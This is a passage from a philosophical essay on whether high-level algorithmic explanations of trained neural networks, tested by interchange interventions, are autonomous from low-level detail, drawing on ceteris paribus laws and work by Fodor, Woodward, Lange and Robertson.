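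Someone who agrees with Fodor and Pylyshyn can answer the argument from corrections. *Marr's Three Levels*, an essay on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation, points out that higher-level explanations idealise a system by treating each part only in terms of its normal inputs and outputs and ignoring the part's internal structure. An error could then be a case in which some part isn't working normally. If a pocket calculator has a faulty chip and gives one wrong sum, an engineer has to examine the chip to explain that sum, but the rules of arithmetic still explain the others.

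This answer is weaker for a trained network than for a calculator. A calculator has a designer, who can say what the chip was supposed to do. In a trained network, every unit follows its rule on every input, including the inputs that the high-level model gets wrong, so the arithmetic gives us no grounds for calling those runs malfunctions. We can call them malfunctions only if we already have a reason to prefer the high-level model to one that fits better.

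Researchers can now test whether a network implements a symbolic algorithm or only approximates one by intervening on the network. Some psychologists had argued that comparing two relations requires a symbolic architecture, and that networks could not generalise on this task. Geiger and colleagues report that trained networks do generalise on it, and the simple circuit fits such a network after a rotation. So a network can spread its information over many units, as Smolensky expected, and still implement a symbolic algorithm. However, this result comes from one small network on one task, and the evidence so far on the carry variable in Llama suggests only an approximation.

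### What exactness guarantees

An exact abstraction guarantees that low-level interventions with the same high-level counterpart have the same high-level results. Philosophers say that the high-level variables then screen off the low-level detail. Whether they do depends on the network, on how we match its states to high-level values, and on which interventions we allow, but not on the rules of the high-level model. A model with the wrong rules can therefore still have variables that screen off the low-level detail.

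Suppose that screening-off holds. Then each high-level intervention h has a single high-level result, whichever low-level intervention we use to bring it about. Call this result g(h). An exact abstraction needs one more thing, which is that the high-level model predicts this result:

g(h) = Run(H_h), for every high-level intervention h.

So an abstraction is exact if and only if its high-level variables screen off low-level detail and its rules are right. If it isn't exact, at least one of these conditions fails, but we can't tell which from the inexactness alone. If only the rules are wrong, the model has a rule error and low-level detail is still irrelevant.

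In that case we can also work out the correct rules. For each variable, we hold the network's counterparts of all the other high-level variables at chosen values and record the value that variable takes. Because of screening-off, it doesn't matter which low-level states we use to produce the chosen values, so the results form a consistent table, which is the variable's new rule. In a layered network where each variable's counterpart lies within one layer, the new rules give the right result for every intervention, provided that the allowed interventions include the ones used to build the tables. This procedure produces the one-row repair of circuit 1.

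If screening-off fails, two interventions, i and j, correspond to the same high-level intervention but have different high-level results. The high-level model makes one prediction for both, so it is wrong about at least one of them, whatever its rules are. This is a grain error, the kind Beckers and Halpern warn against when they say that we should not merge three variables into their sum if two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

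Researchers can check for grain errors with the interchange interventions they already use. They take one base input and two source inputs that give the high-level variable the same value. If the network's output depends on which source they use, the realiser matters, and changing the high-level rules won't fix the error.

This also gives the highest score any rule could reach. For circuit 2, 64 of the 256 interventions on B2 combine a base in which B1 is 0 with a source in which B2 is 1. In half of these, the source's second pair is (0, 0) and the output is 0. In the other half, the pair is (1, 1) and the output is 1. Any rule for C gets at least 32 of the 64 wrong, so no rule can score above 224 out of 256, or 87.5%. The original rule scores 87.5%, so the whole shortfall comes from the grain error. For circuit 1, the score was 75% but the maximum is 100%, so the whole shortfall comes from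 the rule. When only an accuracy is reported, such as the 65% for the carry in Llama, the shortfall could be a mixture of both.

Screening-off always depends on which interventions are allowed. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the low-level model of an object near the ground contains its velocity v, height h and mass m. The high-level model contains only its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. If v is 2, h is 4 and m is 1, the energies are 2 and 39.24. They are the same if v is 1, h is 1 and m is 4, so these are two realisers of one high-level state. If we set the mass to 1 and leave velocity and height alone, the energies stay the same in the first case but drop to 0.5 and 9.81 in the second.

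Beckers and Halpern translate setting only the mass as doing nothing in the high-level model, because an object of any given mass can have any combination of energies. So doing nothing and setting the mass have the same high-level counterpart but different results, and screening-off fails. They restore the abstraction by allowing only interventions that set velocity, height and mass together.

### Do the premises hold?

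Premise 1 just defines explanatory autonomy. Rosenberg (2001) mentions three things a biological explanation might get from molecular processes: completions, corrections and foundations. Only corrections count against autonomy. A foundation explains why a high-level generalisation is true, and a completion fills in how the process works. An autonomous explanation can have both, because neither changes what follows from the high-level facts. Wimsatt (1994) makes a related distinction. We may need lower-level mechanisms to explain why a large-scale state is stable, even if the state's effects don't depend on the details underneath.

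It also matters how much of the low-level detail a correction involves. Wimsatt observes that giving a lot of low-level detail in an explanation implies that the outcome would have been different if the details had been. This is usually false. Siblings differ at thousands or tens of thousands of places in their genes, and most genetic changes have no easily detectable effect. But in sickle-cell anaemia, a single small change in one gene has severe effects. Cases like this show only that some low-level details matter some of the time, not that low-level detail matters in general.

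The argument's conclusion does not reflect this difference. In circuit 2, the realiser of B2 affects the output only if B1 is 0 and B2 is 1. For the other three combinations of B1 and B2, the high-level facts determine the output and the explanation passes the test in premise 1. To conclude that the explanation as a whole isn't autonomous, one has to assume that a single failure removes its autonomy in every case.

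Premise 2 is true of nearly every high-level model that researchers have tested on a trained network. An error counts, however, only if it occurs under an intervention that the high-level model covers. For example, the trouble with setting the mass alone is not evidence that the energy model is wrong about anything it was meant to describe.

Premise 3 is false for rule errors. Geiger and colleagues' imagined network treats one mismatched pair as a match. They describe an amended circuit that differs from the original only in agreeing with the network about that pair, and they say that, strictly speaking, the network implements the amended circuit. The description of this circuit doesn't mention activations or weights. Researchers might have to study activations to find out that it is the right circuit, but how they discover a correction is separate from the correction's content.

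Low-level detail is still necessary to explain why the network treats this pair as a match. But it is also necessary to explain why the network treats the other pairs correctly, and would be even if the original circuit fitted perfectly. Someone who asks for this detail is asking for a foundation, and every high-level explanation of a network leaves such questions to the level below.

Even a grain error doesn't make premise 3 true by itself. We can repair the model of circuit 2 by giving its second variable three values: "both 0", "both 1" and "different". If B1 is 1, the output is 0 for "different" and 1 otherwise. If B1 is 0, the output is 0 for "both 0" and 1 otherwise. This model matches circuit 2 exactly, and it is still high-level because its variables describe relations between inputs, not internal states. Only one way of grouping those states failed. To conclude that high-level explanation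 has failed, one has to assume that if one high-level model fails, they all do.

### The version that survives

The argument can do without both assumptions if its conclusion is narrower and its third premise is stronger:

1. An explanation is autonomous with respect to an outcome only if, given the high-level facts it cites, low-level detail makes no further difference to that outcome.
2. Under interventions that the high-level model covers, two realisers of the same high-level state lead to different outcomes.
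3. No other high-level model removes this difference. Any model that does has to cite low-level detail.
4. So no high-level explanation of these outcomes is autonomous.

The new third premise is true only if the realisers that behave differently have nothing in common that we could state at the high level. We could always avoid grain errors by splitting a variable until every realiser had its own value, but this can't count as a high-level repair, because the result would only be the low-level model with new labels.

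In Brownian motion, for example, a speck of dust jiggles about in still air. The air has the same temperature and pressure on every side of the speck, so neither explains why it moves one way rather than another. It moves because, at any moment, the molecules hitting one side happen to deliver slightly more momentum than those hitting the other. Wimsatt explains that the clusters of collisions behind each visible jump are too short-lived to count as objects in their own right, so there is nothing between the speck and the molecules for a higher-level theory to describe. Predicting which way the speck will jump next therefore requires information about the molecules. Yet a high-level theory can predict very well how far the speck typically travels in a minute from its size and the temperature and viscosity of the air, so that distance has an autonomous explanation even though the direction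 of each jump does not.

It is much harder to show that a trained network has a grain error of this kind. Swapping realisers can show that the error exists, but the third premise is about every high-level model anyone might propose. The failures in Gemma-2 are a plausible candidate, but high-level facts other than position, such as how similar the statements are, might explain some of them.

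## Do laws in other sciences have the same kind of exceptions?

Philosophers call generalisations that have exceptions ceteris paribus laws, after the Latin for "other things being equal". Under the law of demand, the price of a good rises when demand for it rises and supply stays the same, but this fails if the government has capped the price. Birds can fly, but not if they are penguins or have broken wings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) gives other examples from medicine, genetics, psychology and ecology.

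These laws suggest a reply to the argument from corrections. If exceptions destroyed autonomy, no special science would have it. But economists and biologists explain things without help from physics, so exceptions can't destroy autonomy. On this view, a high-level model of a neural network could be imperfect and still autonomous, like the law of demand.

This reply assumes that the exceptions are alike in the two cases. It also assumes that the special sciences are autonomous in the relevant sense, meaning that low-level detail makes no further difference once the high-level facts are fixed. Both assumptions are doubtful for some laws.

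### Exceptions from unusual realisers

*Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) explains how a high-level law can have exceptions even if the physical laws beneath it have none. Fodor thought psychological laws plainly do have exceptions, because people's behaviour sometimes lapses for physiological reasons that don't interest psychologists. The standard view at the time was that each kind of thing in a special science would turn out to match a single physical kind, which would rule out such exceptions if the physical laws had none. Suppose it is a psychological law that state S1 brings about state S2, and that S1 is always the physical state P and S2 is always the physical state Q. If it is an exceptionless law of physics that P brings about Q, the psychological law can't have exceptions either.

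Fodor proposes instead that a high-level state can have many realisers. S1 might be realised by P1, P2 or P3, and S2 by Q1, Q2 or Q3. Physical laws determine what each of these states leads to. If P1 leads to Q2 and P2 leads to Q1, the psychological law that S1 leads to S2 holds in both cases. But if P3 leads to something that doesn't realise S2, the psychological law fails whenever S1 is realised by P3, even though no physical law has failed.

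Circuit 2, the circuit with a grain error, has exceptions of this kind. It always follows its own rules, but on two inputs its state for (1, 1), which counts as B2 = 1, leads to an output that the original circuit doesn't predict.

So the exceptions that Fodor describes are grain errors, and they are a poor defence of autonomy in Woodward's sense. If P1 and P3 both realise S1 but lead to different outcomes, low-level detail matters even after we know that the system is in S1. Fodor accepts that scientists will explain such exceptions at the lower level. His own notion of autonomy allows this, because it requires only that high-level kinds don't match physical ones. But anyone who uses his account to defend a model of a network concedes that the exceptions need low-level explanations.

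Fodor gives a reason for tolerating exceptions. Economists could get rid of them by treating every physical form of money as a separate kind. But Gresham's law would then stop being a generalisation about money and become an endless list of what happens with strings of wampum (shell beads some Native American peoples used in exchange), dollar bills, cheques and so on.

### Exceptions from outside

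Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987) gives a different kind of example: a meandering river erodes its outside bank unless the river freezes or somebody builds a dam or lines the bank with concrete. Geologists can't list every such exception in geological terms, because geology doesn't cover why people build dams or line riverbanks. Fodor concludes that a special science usually can't explain its exceptions in its own vocabulary, although some other science can.

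A concrete wall interferes with a river from outside, rather than being an unusual realiser of one. Something similar could happen in a network if a part that the high-level model leaves out occasionally overrides the result. Two runs could then agree on every high-level variable but differ in their output, so low-level detail would matter here too, unless researchers could add the interfering part to the model as a new high-level variable.

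Donald Davidson's *Mental Events* (1970) distinguishes two kinds of rough generalisation by the vocabulary needed to make them exact. A generalisation is homonomic if we can make it more exact by adding conditions in the same vocabulary. It is heteronomic if there is an exact law behind it that we can state only in a different vocabulary. Davidson argues that physics has homonomic generalisations because it aims to cover everything that can affect the events it describes. He argues that psychology can't cover everything that affects people's minds, since much of it isn't mental.

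The argument from corrections in effect claims that high-level explanations of networks are heteronomic. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Homonomic and Heteronomic Generalizations* points out that an exact law might mix two vocabularies, a possibility that Davidson's two categories leave out. A corrected explanation of a network could easily be mixed in this way, keeping the high-level rule and adding a low-level condition such as "unless this unit's activation is above 0.7". In the case of Gemma-2 and the list of ten statements, researchers partly corrected the explanation by restricting it to certain positions in the list, which is a homonomic correction. They improved it further by using activations, so the best description so far is mixed.

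### The pressure of a gas

An idea about molecules can also lead to a homonomic correction, as the history of the gas laws shows. The ideal gas law gives the pressure P of n moles of gas in a volume V at a temperature T:

P = nRT / V

R is a constant, about 0.08206 if we measure volume in litres, pressure in atmospheres and temperature in kelvins. For one mole of carbon dioxide in one litre at 300 K, the law predicts 0.08206 × 300 / 1, or about 24.6 atmospheres.

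This is too high. The physicist Johannes van der Waals reasoned that molecules take up some of the space in the container, and that they also attract one another, which weakens their push on the walls. The resulting equation has one constant for each effect:

P = nRT / (V − nb) − an² / V²

For carbon dioxide, b is about 0.0427 and a is about 3.59 in the same units. The first term is then 24.62 / 0.9573, or 25.72, and the second is 3.59, so the predicted pressure is about 22.1 atmospheres. The ideal gas law's prediction is 11% higher.

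Van der Waals was thinking about molecules, but the variables in his equation are the amount, volume, temperature and pressure of the gas, not the states of individual molecules. The equation also has two constants that chemists can estimate for each gas by measuring pressures. Chemists can use it to check where the simpler law is accurate enough. If the same mole of carbon dioxide fills 100 litres, the two predictions differ by only about 0.1%. The van der Waals equation isn't exact either, but chemists who need more accuracy can use equations with more constants.

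The ideal gas law therefore has a rule error. For a given type and amount of gas at a given volume and temperature, the arrangement of the molecules makes no difference to the pressure we measure, except for arrangements too improbable to matter. The pressure of a gas has an autonomous explanation even though the best-known law about it is wrong. The reply from the special sciences is strongest for laws like this one and for models of networks whose errors have the same source.

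### Exceptions that ecologists can explain

In ecology, explanations of exceptions often don't come from lower levels, although Wimsatt and Fodor both expect them to. According to the competitive exclusion principle, two species that depend on the same limited resource in the same place can't coexist indefinitely, because the better competitor will eventually eliminate the other.

There are many apparent exceptions. Dozens of plankton species live in the same water and compete for the same few nutrients. One explanation is that conditions change with the seasons, so no species stays ahead long enough to eliminate the rest. On rocky shores, starfish can keep several species going by eating the mussels that would otherwise crowd them out. When the ecologist Robert Paine removed the starfish from a stretch of shore in the 1960s, many other species disappeared. Elsewhere, competitors can coexist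 because each does better in some parts of the environment.

Seasons, predators and patches are all ecological conditions, and ecologists can see why a starfish's presence makes a difference without studying its molecules. If they can list all such conditions, they can add them to the principle and have an exact law in ecological terms.

This is a good reason not to assume that only individual activations can explain a network's exceptions. A researcher who finds that a model fails on some inputs may have overlooked a high-level variable that would explain the failures, as the starfish did in the ecological case. But one example from ecology doesn't show that every exception can be explained at its own level. For example, someone who is thirsty and believes there is water in the next room will normally go and get it. If a stroke prevents this, the explanation comes from neurology, and there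 is no psychological explanation to use instead.

### Is "other things being equal" an empty phrase?

Some philosophers think that ceteris paribus laws are themselves in trouble, in which case a comparison with them is little help. The law of demand is false unless we add "other things being equal", but adding the phrase may make it trivial, since any case where prices don't rise with demand could be counted as an exception. Earman, Roberts and Smith, in *Ceteris Paribus Lost* (2002), argue that adding this phrase to an otherwise good claim makes it untestable.

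One common answer is that physics also has laws with exceptions, so the special sciences are "no worse off", as *How the Ceteris Paribus Laws of Physics Lie* describes the view. Earman and colleagues reply that the supposed examples from physics aren't genuine. When physicists say that planets move in ellipses, other things being equal, they can state exactly what the phrase excludes, namely any significant force other than the sun's gravity. By contrast, the list of exceptions to "birds can fly" seems endless. Even if physics did have such laws, defenders of network explanations couldn't use this answer, because the low-level rules of a network are exact.

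The objection also depends on what "equal" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the phrase sometimes means only that other factors stay the same, rather than that nothing interferes. For example, a rise in a driver's blood alcohol makes an accident more likely if everything else stays the same. Researchers can test such claims with a randomised experiment, even if they don't know what all the other factors are. They can do better with a network, because they can change one part of its internal state while holding the input and everything else upstream fixed.

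#### Completing the law

For the harder cases, Fodor proposed in 1991 that a hedged law is true because of facts at a lower level. Fischer Servi (2005), in *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws*, reconstructs the debate between Fodor and Stephen Schiffer, who denied that psychology has any true laws. The debate centres on what they call completers. Suppose that thirst makes people drink, other things being equal. A particular brain state that realises thirst isn't enough to make someone drink. Other conditions must also hold, such as water within reach and working muscles. These conditions are the completer for that realiser. The simplest proposal is that the law is true if every realiser of thirst has a completer.

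Schiffer objected that a mental state could have a vast number of realisers, and that some of them might have no completer, meaning no conditions under which they would lead to the expected behaviour. A single realiser like that would make the law false. Fodor answered that the law can still be true if that realiser has completers in many other laws about the same mental state. A brain state that never led to drinking could still be thirst if it did most of the other things that thirst does.

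This is too permissive because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it makes "thirsty people eat salt, other things being equal" true. No realiser of thirst has a completer for that law, but the realisers have completers in many other laws about thirst, which is all Fodor required. One remedy is to also require that enough of the realisers have completers for the law in question.

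Fodor's answer gives a reason to keep classifying a deviant realiser in the usual way. In circuit 2, the state for (1, 1) deviates only when B1 is 0, so we might still count it as B2 = 1. The case for this would be stronger for a variable that a large language model used in many different tasks, because the deviant state could behave as expected in more situations. However, classifying a state with others doesn't make it behave like them, so the grain error remains.

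#### Paying for exceptions

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey suggested in 1995 that anyone who says "other things being equal" promises to explain each exception by an independent factor, meaning one that also explains something other than the exception. If demand rises and the price doesn't, an economist can point to a price cap, for which there is plenty of other evidence. If the only evidence of interference is that the price failed to rise, the economist hasn't kept the promise.

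Earman and Roberts (1999) found a counterexample to this account too: the claim that spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. A wooden ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, along with many other things about the ball. The same is true of every other ball that doesn't conduct. So the claim passes the test, although being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity.

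This problem is worse for neural networks. A network's activations completely explain every output, and they also explain other things, such as the activations in later layers. We can therefore explain each failure of any proposed algorithm by an independent factor. Someone could claim that a language model answers "Paris" to every question, other things being equal, and explain away every exception by citing activations. So Pietroski and Rey's test can't separate good high-level models of a network from bad ones.

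Researchers don't need the phrase. They can report an interchange intervention accuracy, such as the 65% for the carry in Llama, which is a definite claim that could have turned out to be false. Earman and Roberts similarly propose reading the generalisations of the special sciences as statistical claims. Interventions also show which factors are irrelevant. A copper ball still conducts after we hammer it flat, so its roundness doesn't matter. Likewise, if we exchange a part of a network that plays no role, the output stays the same.

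Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, defends the phrase "other things being equal" in another way. For example, other things being equal, inflation tends to rise when a government prints money to pay its debts. On Strevens's account, this is a claim about whatever mechanism links the two, and the phrase rules out anything that undermines or interferes with that mechanism. Economists can make the claim without knowing what the mechanism is, so a hedged law can have definite content even if its users can't state that content in full. Researchers may be able to state it for a neural network, but if they have to describe the mechanism in terms of activations to do so, they have used low-level detail to say when the high-level law applies.

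### Butterflies and islands

Rosenberg's criticism of biological explanation goes beyond genetics. Biologists say that buckeye butterflies have spots that look like eyes on their wings because the spots deter birds. Rosenberg argues that no law of nature backs this up. Birds may evolve the ability to tell the spots from real eyes, the butterflies may respond by evolving a nasty taste, and so on. Even if none of this ever happens, it could have. So on his view the generalisation about eyespots is only a historical fact, and molecular biology has to complete and correct the explanation.

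Lange replies in *The autonomy of functional biology* (2004) that this argument is circular. It assumes that a law of biology must hold in every situation that the laws of physics and natural selection allow, and so assumes from the start that biology has no further laws of its own. Lange proposes instead that a science's generalisations are laws for that science if they are reliable enough for its purposes and would have stayed reliable under every change that is relevant to the science and consistent with them. A doctor may want to know whether a patient would have survived with earlier treatment, but not whether the patient would have survived if humans had evolved differently. The possibility of a different evolutionary history therefore doesn't count against a law of medicine.

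Lange's main example comes from the study of species on islands. The area law relates the number of species S in a group, such as land birds, to the area A of an island:

S = cA^z

The constants c and z depend on the group of species and the group of islands. If z is 0.25, for example, an island half the size of another has about 84% as many species. There are exceptions. A small island may have more species than a large one if it is closer to the mainland or has more varied habitats. Ecologists can describe both exceptions without mentioning physics or even genes.

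Lange argues that the area law would still hold under some changes to the laws of physics. If birds had organs that slightly weakened gravity and helped them take off, small islands would still be harder to hit by chance than large ones. An explanation that traced every bird's journey to Mauritius would leave this out, because it would rely on the actual laws of physics. Lange therefore thinks the ecological explanation is irreducible. But the detailed explanation can explain why Mauritius has those particular species, and exactly that many. The area law explains only why the number isn't much higher or lower, so any autonomy it has is limited to the rough number.

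We can change a network's low-level rules instead of just imagining the change. In the hand-built network that compares two pairs, we can double every weight going into the first hidden layer and halve every weight coming out of it. ReLU turns a doubled input into a doubled output, so the two changes cancel and the network's outputs stay the same. The original circuit still fits exactly. It holds for a range of networks with different arithmetic, much as the area law would hold for birds with different physics.

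Lange also requires a law to capture the main causes at work, which a decent accuracy score doesn't guarantee. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. Since there is no such substance, Lange says its "laws" would not be laws of any science even if their predictions were accurate enough. It would be a small-scale version of the same mistake to conclude that the location in GPT-2 that scored about 78% for the final answer held that answer, since it seems to have held one of the inputs instead.

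It is harder to decide whose purposes should count. Biologists who study islands can ignore crowded chicken farms, where the area law would fail badly, because their science is not about farms. For language models, there is no established science that defines which inputs matter. Someone who wants to know when a model will go wrong is interested in the cases that someone else would like to leave out.

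Lange compares bad qualifications to a law to the excuses of a runner who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile and then, after each failure, adds "except on this track" or "except on sunny Tuesdays in March". Researchers make the same excuse if they exclude inputs only after seeing a high-level model fail on them. In the Gemma-2 experiment, researchers avoided this by predicting which new inputs the high-level model would fit.

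### Exceptions in a system that we can inspect

Economists can't track everyone who affects a price, so they may have to use the law of demand whether or not it is autonomous. Fodor considers the view that all special sciences exist because of such practical limits. On this view, we do psychology only because brains are hidden and neurons are small, and if "brains were on the outside" we would do neurology instead. Fodor rejects this view because we wouldn't know what to look for even with the brain in full view and, more importantly, because the kinds that psychologists need may cut across the kinds that neurologists recognise. Loewer complains that Fodor wavers between treating autonomy as a matter of what we can know and as a matter of how the world is.

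Researchers can repeat any run of a neural network exactly and read every activation, so they can't excuse an exception by saying that its causes are out of reach. If a high-level explanation of a network is autonomous, it must be because of how the network works. But Fodor's point about not knowing what to look for still applies. Researchers can read all of Llama's activations as it adds 17 and 25, yet nobody has found a satisfactory carry variable in them.

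Because networks of this kind are deterministic, we can also state any exception trivially, without mentioning activations, by listing the inputs on which the high-level model fails. For circuit 2, the list has only two entries. Both models have the same inputs, so the list is in high-level terms. This might seem to show that no correction ever requires low-level detail.

It doesn't, because the list for circuit 2 covers only ordinary runs and leaves out the errors that appear on other inputs when someone overrides the state for the second pair. We would have to list interventions as well, and such lists soon become enormous. There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, which gives about 66 million combinations of a base and a source. If the carry model failed on a third of them, as it did in the benchmark's test of Llama, the list would have about 22 million entries. For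 ordinary text, the list would be impossible to write down, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10^94 inputs of just 20 items.

Even a complete list of failures would not be a useful explanation unless its entries had something in common. The van der Waals equation uses two numbers per gas to correct the ideal gas law at every volume and temperature within its range. A list of failures corrects only the cases on it and doesn't help us predict new ones. So the question for the argument from corrections should be whether the exceptions have a compact high-level description. "The second pair is (1, 1) and the first is mismatched" is such a description, but a list of twenty-two million sums with no known pattern is not.

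The last difference is that laws in other sciences are based on many cases. Economists have seen the law of demand hold in many markets, and biologists know that human windpipes have rings of cartilage because they have examined many of them. If one patient's windpipe has no rings, the others give us a reason to treat that patient as the exception. With an explanation of a single trained network, we have no other cases to compare. Copies of the network don't count as further cases, because they all have the same weights and make the same mistakes.

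Researchers can partly make up for this by testing the same high-level model on other networks. In the benchmark, the variable for the position of the right answer to colour questions fitted well in three language models, while the carry variable fitted badly in both models tested. The first result is some evidence of a regularity that extends beyond one set of weights, although three models are a very small sample.

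It may not matter much whether an explanation of one network counts as a law. Woodward (2000) argues in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* that a generalisation can explain if it is invariant, meaning it would continue to hold under a relevant range of changes. It can be invariant even if it has exceptions or holds only in a limited region of space and time. A high-level model of one network could meet this standard if it kept giving the right results as researchers changed the inputs and swapped internal states. Woodward adds that invariance, unlike being a law, is a matter of degree.

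## Can an explanation be autonomous to a degree?

If explanations can be more or less invariant, perhaps they can also be more or less autonomous. A high-level model that is wrong on a few inputs would then lose only a little of its autonomy, and the argument from corrections would show only that its autonomy is incomplete. Woodward introduced conditional irrelevance partly to describe how autonomous a high-level explanation is.

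### Complete and nearly complete irrelevance

Woodward defines conditional irrelevance in terms of interventions. Let E be the outcome we want to explain, X the high-level variables and Y the low-level ones. Y is irrelevant to E, conditional on X, if all of the following are true:

- Some interventions on X change E.
- Some interventions on Y change E.
- Once an intervention has fixed the value of X, no further intervention on Y that is consistent with that value changes E.

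Requiring that Y can change E excludes trivial cases. The colour of a computer's casing never affects the output of the network running on it, so its irrelevance is no evidence of how good a high-level explanation is.

Conditional irrelevance is stronger than multiple realisability, which requires only that some different low-level states count as the same high-level state. Conditional irrelevance requires that all such states lead to the same outcome. In circuit 2, the faulty circuit with a grain error, B2 = 1 meets only the weaker condition, because its two realisers, the states for (0, 0) and (1, 1), lead to different outputs when the first pair is mismatched.

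Woodward grants that complete irrelevance may not be common and suggests weaker versions. Low-level detail might be irrelevant for all but a few rare low-level values. Or it might be irrelevant for every value within some large range, including the values most likely to occur "around here right now".

A gas comes very close to the complete version. A randomly chosen arrangement of its molecules has zero probability of being one of the exceptions. Woodward also cites the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who point out that engineers can model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks. If large-scale behaviour were sensitive to every microscopic detail, a situation they call "model chaos", physics could not exist as a science.

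### Full, apparent and partial autonomy

Robertson develops Woodward's idea, starting from Loewer's criticism of Fodor. Loewer asks us to imagine two worlds with the same physical facts and laws of physics. In one, Gresham's law is an additional law of economics that physics does not settle, and the other has no such law.

These worlds do not seem to differ in any other way. People in both hoard gold when paper money arrives, because the physical facts determine who hoards what. The same things would also have happened in both if the government had printed less money, because the laws of physics determine that too. Economists in both would collect the same evidence and make the same predictions. The additional law could matter only to questions about what would happen if physics were different, and no experiment can answer those. Loewer concludes that irreducible laws of this kind would be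 redundant.

Robertson agrees that this kind of full autonomy is implausible, but denies that the only alternative is merely apparent autonomy. If autonomy were merely apparent, the special sciences would seem independent of physics only because physics is too hard for us to apply. Robertson objects that sciences that ignore physics would then succeed so often only by luck. Political autonomy suggests a middle option, since a region can govern itself in many ways while still depending on the state for money or trade agreements.

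Robertson calls this intermediate kind generalised autonomy and defines it with probabilities. Let A and B be high-level facts, and let b be a low-level state that realises B. Then A is autonomous from b, given B, if

- P(A | b) > P(A), and
- P(A | B and b) ≈ P(A | B).

Here P(A | b) means the probability of A given b. In words, the low-level state b makes A more likely, but once we know B, learning b hardly changes the probability of A. In the kettle example, A is the water boiling, B is the temperature of 100°C, and b is the exact motion of the molecules.

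The equality is only approximate if some realisers of B don't lead to A in the usual way. Robertson calls these deviant microstates, a term from statistical mechanics. For example, the Game of Life is a simulation on a grid of squares that are each on or off, and a fixed rule determines each square's next state from its neighbours. Patterns called gliders travel diagonally across the grid at a steady speed, so we can predict where a glider will be from where it is now. But the prediction fails if debris gets in the glider's path and destroys it, so two grids can have a glider in the same place although only one of the gliders will survive.

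We can inspect every part of the Game of Life, as we can with a neural network, so ignorance of the squares isn't why the rule about gliders works.

Robertson attributes autonomy to particular facts rather than to whole theories. Evolutionary biology can explain why European robins migrate without mentioning quantum mechanics, but explaining how they navigate requires it. Similarly, a high-level model of a network could give an autonomous explanation of one outcome and a hardly autonomous explanation of another.

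### Probabilities for circuit 2

Suppose all 16 inputs to circuit 2 are equally likely. The original circuit predicts that C is 0 if the first pair is mismatched and the second pair matches. The table gives the probability that C really is 0, before and after we learn which low-level state is present.

| High-level facts | Probability that C = 0 | Probability once we know the realiser |
| --- | --- | --- |
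| B1 = 0, B2 = 1 | 1/2 | 1 for (0, 0), 0 for (1, 1) |
| B1 = 0, B2 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 = 1, B2 = 1 | 0 | 0 for both |
| B1 = 1, B2 = 0 | 1 | 1 |

Screening-off is exact in every row except the top one, where it fails badly. Neither 1 nor 0 is a good approximation to 1/2.

The failure looks much smaller if the deviant realiser is rare. If (1, 1) made up only 2% of the matching pairs, the 1/2 would become 0.98. Learning that the state is the one for (0, 0) would then raise the probability only from 0.98 to 1, but learning that it is the one for (1, 1) would lower it from 0.98 to 0. So Robertson's approximate equality holds for the common realiser but not for the rare one. In a case like this, it can only mean that the two probabilities are close for most realisers, weighted by how often each occurs.

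Making (1, 1) rarer changes the inputs but not the circuit, so the degree of autonomy depends on the inputs as well as the system. Someone could measure 0.98 on one set of inputs and then use the same circuit on another where (1, 1) is as common as (0, 0). The high-level explanation would fail half the time there when B1 is 0 and B2 is 1.

Exceptions don't always count against screening-off. Robertson observes that some smokers with every known risk factor never develop cancer, and that this may be due to pure chance in how cells mutate. If so, P(A | B) is less than 1, but screening-off is exact because no low-level detail would improve the prediction.

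The networks discussed here are deterministic, so they can't have exceptions of this kind. Their complete low-level state settles the output, which makes P(A | B and b) either 1 or 0. If the high-level facts leave an outcome with a probability of 0.98, some low-level detail must account for the other 0.02. (Language models often pick their next word at random, but the network computes the probability of each word deterministically, and those probabilities are what an explanation of the network has to account for.)

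### Ruling out the exceptions

Robertson deals with deviant microstates by adding background conditions that exclude them. We already do this when we say that water boils at 100°C "under normal conditions", since it boils at a lower temperature on top of Everest. If a rare gene protected some smokers from cancer, we could likewise claim only that smoking causes cancer in people without the gene.

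For circuit 2, requiring B1 to be 1 is enough. C then always equals B2, whichever realiser of B2 is present. This condition excludes half of the inputs, including the four where both pairs are mismatched, for which the original circuit gives the correct output. A narrower condition, "B1 is 1 or B2 is 0", excludes only four inputs. Both conditions use only high-level variables, so the restricted explanation is completely autonomous over the remaining inputs.

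This isn't always possible. Robertson imagines a pigeon called Sophie who pecks at red targets unless the light has a wavelength of exactly 653 nanometres. We can make the generalisation exact by excluding that wavelength, but wavelength is the low-level variable we were supposed to be able to ignore once we knew the target was red. Robertson accepts that discovering the right background conditions may take a detailed study of the low level. The argument from corrections supports a stronger objection to Sophie's case, that even stating the condition requires low-level terms.

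Robertson contrasts Sophie with the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease. Of the two main types of cholesterol, low-density promotes heart disease and high-density inhibits it, so two people with the same total can have quite different risks. Robertson argues that no background condition would make the difference between the types matter less, and that a causal model therefore has to include both. Sophie's case is supposed to be different because the claim about red targets is an approximation that we can improve.

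However, these cases seem to differ only in degree. Among people whose cholesterol is exactly 70% low-density, total cholesterol fixes the amount of each type, so it screens off the low-level detail. This background condition is useless because it excludes nearly everybody, whereas excluding one wavelength leaves nearly every red target. By this standard, circuit 2 is more like the cholesterol case if (1, 1) makes up half of the matching pairs, and more like Sophie if it makes up 2% of them.

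### Autonomy as all or nothing

In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies ask whether a mental state can cause an action if the brain state that realises it is already enough to bring the action about. They argue that a cause has to make a difference to its effect, and they define this in a way that allows no exceptions. F makes a difference to G if G is present in every relevantly similar situation with F and absent in every one without F.

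For example, suppose a drug cures everyone who takes at least 150 mg and nobody who takes less. A patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. Taking exactly 150 mg didn't, since 200 mg would also have worked, and neither did taking more than 50 mg, since 100 mg would have failed.

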